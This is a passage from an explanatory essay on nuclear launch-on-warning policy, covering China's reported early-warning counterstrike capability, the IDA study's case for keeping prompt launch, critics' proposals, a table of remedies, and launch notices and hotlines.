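China traditionally planned to absorb an attack and retaliate afterwards. The Pentagon now believes that it is building an "early warning counterstrike" capability, which would let it launch before the incoming warheads explode. Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, summarises the evidence:

- Chinese infrared satellites can reportedly detect an ICBM within 90 seconds of launch, and an alert reaches a command centre within three to four minutes.
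- Large ground radars can probably confirm the satellites' warning, as in the American two-sensor check.
- China has probably loaded more than 100 missiles into three new silo fields, which have room for up to 320.

In December 2024 China also fired several ICBMs in quick succession. According to The Washington Times (2025), the Pentagon took this as a sign that China could launch silo missiles as fast as such a counterstrike requires.

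Almost all of this comes from the Pentagon, which has reasons to emphasise Chinese capabilities. Korda's team at the Federation of American Scientists monitors the silo fields by commercial satellite and has not found enough evidence to confirm that the silos are loaded, although the Pentagon may have other sources. The silos themselves are easy to see, and they give China the same problem that the United States has had since the 1960s. China would also depend on a relatively new warning system, as the Soviet Union did on the night of Petrov's alarm.

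### The case for keeping prompt launch

Congress ordered the IDA study. The House of Representatives first wanted it to examine a smaller role for launch under attack, but the Senate would not agree, and they compromised on a study of the President's decision time. Chambers and colleagues interviewed 33 specialists, held a workshop and ran two tabletop exercises. They acknowledge that many of their conclusions are subjective.

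Supporters of keeping the ability to launch the silo missiles quickly see two deterrent benefits. Russia could not be confident of destroying the missiles on the ground, so a first strike would look less effective. Russia would also have to worry about how a president with only minutes to think might respond, perhaps with hundreds of weapons. This second benefit is hard to separate from the danger, because critics fear the same hasty and unpredictable decision after a false alarm.

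Most of the study's proposals would help leaders use their time better. Officials could write a handbook for each likely crisis, give the President a visual display to go with the voices on the call, and hold a yearly exercise for senior advisers. If the President were too busy to practise, a former elected official could stand in. Chambers and colleagues think this kind of preparation offers the most benefit for the least money.

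Few of the proposals would add time. The study concludes that even perfect sensors would add only seconds or minutes in a large attack, because the missiles' flight time sets the limit. Spotting an enemy's preparations before launch could add much more time, though the IDA team recognises that analysts might read too much into what they see. The team also proposes command links that would survive an attack, plans to send more submarines to sea and protect the bombers in a crisis, and a new ICBM that engineers could later make mobile.

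Chambers and colleagues at IDA reject giving up prompt launch. They expect that doing so would weaken deterrence and worry allies, and that an adversary might find out even if Washington changed the policy secretly. They also note that the Obama administration's 2010 posture review and a 2009 commission co-chaired by William Perry, a former defense secretary, both rejected taking missiles off alert. They think the world has become more dangerous since then.

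The study argues that Russia and China can't be very worried about a surprise American attack, because both leave most of their mobile missiles in garrison in peacetime. This weakens the study's own case, because by the same reasoning the United States could relax too. The study calls a massive surprise attack the least likely of the situations in which a president might need to launch quickly, and American submarines at sea are at least as hard to destroy as a mobile missile in garrison.

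### The critics' answer

Blair calls a six-minute deadline "ridiculous" and wants the United States to eliminate both its silo missiles and launch on warning. It would then depend mainly on submarines, which can wait months for an order. Perry eventually came close to this position. By 2016 he was publicly calling for the country to scrap its silo missiles, partly because a president might fire them after a false alarm. His later view makes the 2009 commission, which he chaired, weaker support for the IDA study than it appears.

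Former energy secretary Ernest Moniz and former senator Sam Nunn make a more cautious proposal in NTI's *Three Steps to Avert an Accidental Nuclear War*. They want the United States and Russia to end their prompt-launch postures and order their military experts to study how to give leaders more time. They are especially worried that hackers could insert a false warning and make an innocent country look responsible.

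The disagreement depends on how much the option of prompt launch reduces the risk of surprise attack and how much it adds to the risk of war by false alarm. As a rough example, suppose that a massive surprise attack would come once in 1,000 years without the option, a chance of 0.1% a year, and that keeping the option halves that chance. The option then lowers the yearly chance of attack by 0.05 percentage points. If the two kinds of war are equally bad, the option is worth keeping only if it raises the yearly chance of war by false alarm by less than that.

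Barrett and colleagues' median estimate of that risk was 0.9% a year for both countries together, and their range began at 0.02%. At the median, American prompt launch would fail the test even if it accounted for only a tenth of the risk. It would pass at the bottom of the range. Someone who trusts the officers as much as Chambers and colleagues do can reasonably choose the low figure, but they give no estimate of their own for either risk.

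### What would each remedy gain?

| Remedy | Time gained | Main risk added |
|---|---|---|
| Better sensors | Seconds or minutes | Little |
| Command posts and links that survive | Leaders can wait out the attack | Little, but expensive |
| A policy of riding out an attack | Hours or days | Silo missiles lost in a real attack |
| Retiring the silo missiles | Hours or days | Fewer targets for an attacker to destroy |
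| Taking silo missiles off alert | Hours or days | A race to restore alert in a crisis |
| Orders that take effect only after confirmed explosions | None, but a mistaken order lapses | The final signal might not get through |

The gains of hours or days depend on the second row of the table, because leaders who expect to lose contact with the submarines will still feel pressure to act early. The two sides agree on the importance of the command system. Blair would make it the top priority in modernising the nuclear forces, even at the expense of new weapons, and Chambers and colleagues also give it priority. Ford thinks that better command links, together with missile defences, could make riding out an attack believable without taking any missiles off alert. The defences are the more doubtful part of his proposal, since Russia or China might respond by keeping more missiles ready to launch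 at short notice.

A ride-out policy costs almost nothing, but it could change very little. General Butler said that official Cold War policy already assumed the country could absorb the first wave of an attack, but that the people running the forces "never accepted" this. As long as crews can launch the missiles in minutes and practise doing so, a president could abandon the policy during the call.

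Retiring the missiles would be much harder to reverse. The main objection in the IDA study is that an attacker now has to hit hundreds of silos spread over several thousand square miles. Without those silos, an attacker might be able to destroy all the American strategic forces by striking a small number of targets. But it would have to find the submarines at sea, which nobody can currently do, according to the same study. The objection would become serious if better tracking, perhaps using AI, made submarines vulnerable.

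Taking missiles off alert means physically changing them in a way that takes hours or days to undo. Chambers and colleagues fear that in a crisis each side would rush to undo the change, and that whichever finished first might attack before the other was ready. They also expect crews to lose skill without daily practice. In 1991 Washington and Moscow took thousands of warheads off alert without such problems, but Ford notes that both governments mostly chose weapons they no longer wanted.

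The danger of the race would depend on which weapons stay on alert. If both countries kept enough submarines at sea, the side that finished first would still face retaliation and would gain little by attacking. The objection is therefore much stronger against taking whole arsenals off alert than against taking only silo missiles off alert. Russia relies more on its land-based missiles, though, so Chambers and colleagues doubt that it would accept a deal limited to them.

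If Russia could verify that the American missiles were off alert, its officers would also have good reason to disbelieve a screen showing hundreds of them in flight. Most of the other remedies help only the country that adopts them.

The last remedy in the table separates the decision from the launch. The President could give an order immediately, but crews would carry it out only once sensors had confirmed nuclear explosions on American soil. None of the six false alarms from 1960 to 1995 would have met that condition. Even with the delay, the silo missiles might be launched before they were destroyed. Submarine warheads aimed at bomber bases and command centres might explode 10 to 15 minutes into an ICBM attack, and by the earlier time budget an order could go out as late as 22 minutes into it.

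This would work only if the final signal got through after the first explosions, and if those explosions didn't stop the missiles as they climbed. It would also have to require several explosions, so that one terrorist bomb during a false alarm could not release the order. A president might also approve a conditional order too easily, thinking the sensors would catch any mistake.

### Launch notices, shared data and hotlines

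Countries can also prevent some false alarms by telling each other what they are about to launch. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to give at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches. That agreement is separate from New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, which expired in February 2026. Moscow had offered to keep to the limits, but six months after the treaty expired the two sides had not agreed on a replacement, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026).

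In August 2026 the United States and 40 other countries called for advance notice of all ICBM, SLBM and space launches, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (*Более 40 стран призвали заранее уведомлять о пусках баллистических ракет*, 2026). Russia's foreign ministry rejected the appeal as baseless, according to the state broadcaster RT (*В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет*, 2026). China has shown no interest in a notification agreement with the United States, according to the Pentagon report that Korda summarises.

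Launch notices would not have prevented most of the famous false alarms, because only the Norwegian alarm of 1995 began with a real launch. The scientists had sent a notice in that case, but it evidently did not reassure the Russians watching the radar. Notices would be more useful for the growing number of ambiguous missile tests that Blair says are now reported to presidents, but only if they reach the crew at the console as well as the foreign ministry.

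Sharing warning data could help with a wider range of alarms. In 1995, American satellite data might have shown the Russians that no submarine had fired. The two countries agreed in 2000 to set up a joint data centre in Moscow, but it never opened. In 2019 Chambers and colleagues still listed American help for Russia's warning system as a "long-standing proposal". The main difficulty is trust, because Russian officers would be relying on data from the country they suspected of attacking. They would find it easier to believe American data about a launch by someone else.

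The hotline that Washington and Moscow have had since 1963 has a similar weakness, because an attacker would deny an attack just as an innocent government would. If both were equally likely to deny it, the denial would have a likelihood ratio of 1, and a 16% chance that an alarm was real would stay at 16%. A call is more useful when one side needs to admit an accidental launch or explain an action such as starting its bombers' engines, as happened in June 1980.

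The United States, China and Russia may hold new talks on nuclear risks. Their leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks". Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026), in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, report that the leaders gave no time frame and made no arms-control commitments. China has long resisted formal nuclear talks, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than the other two countries', so agreeing to any dialogue is a change. Launch notices would be a natural first topic, since they would not require any of the three to give up a weapon.
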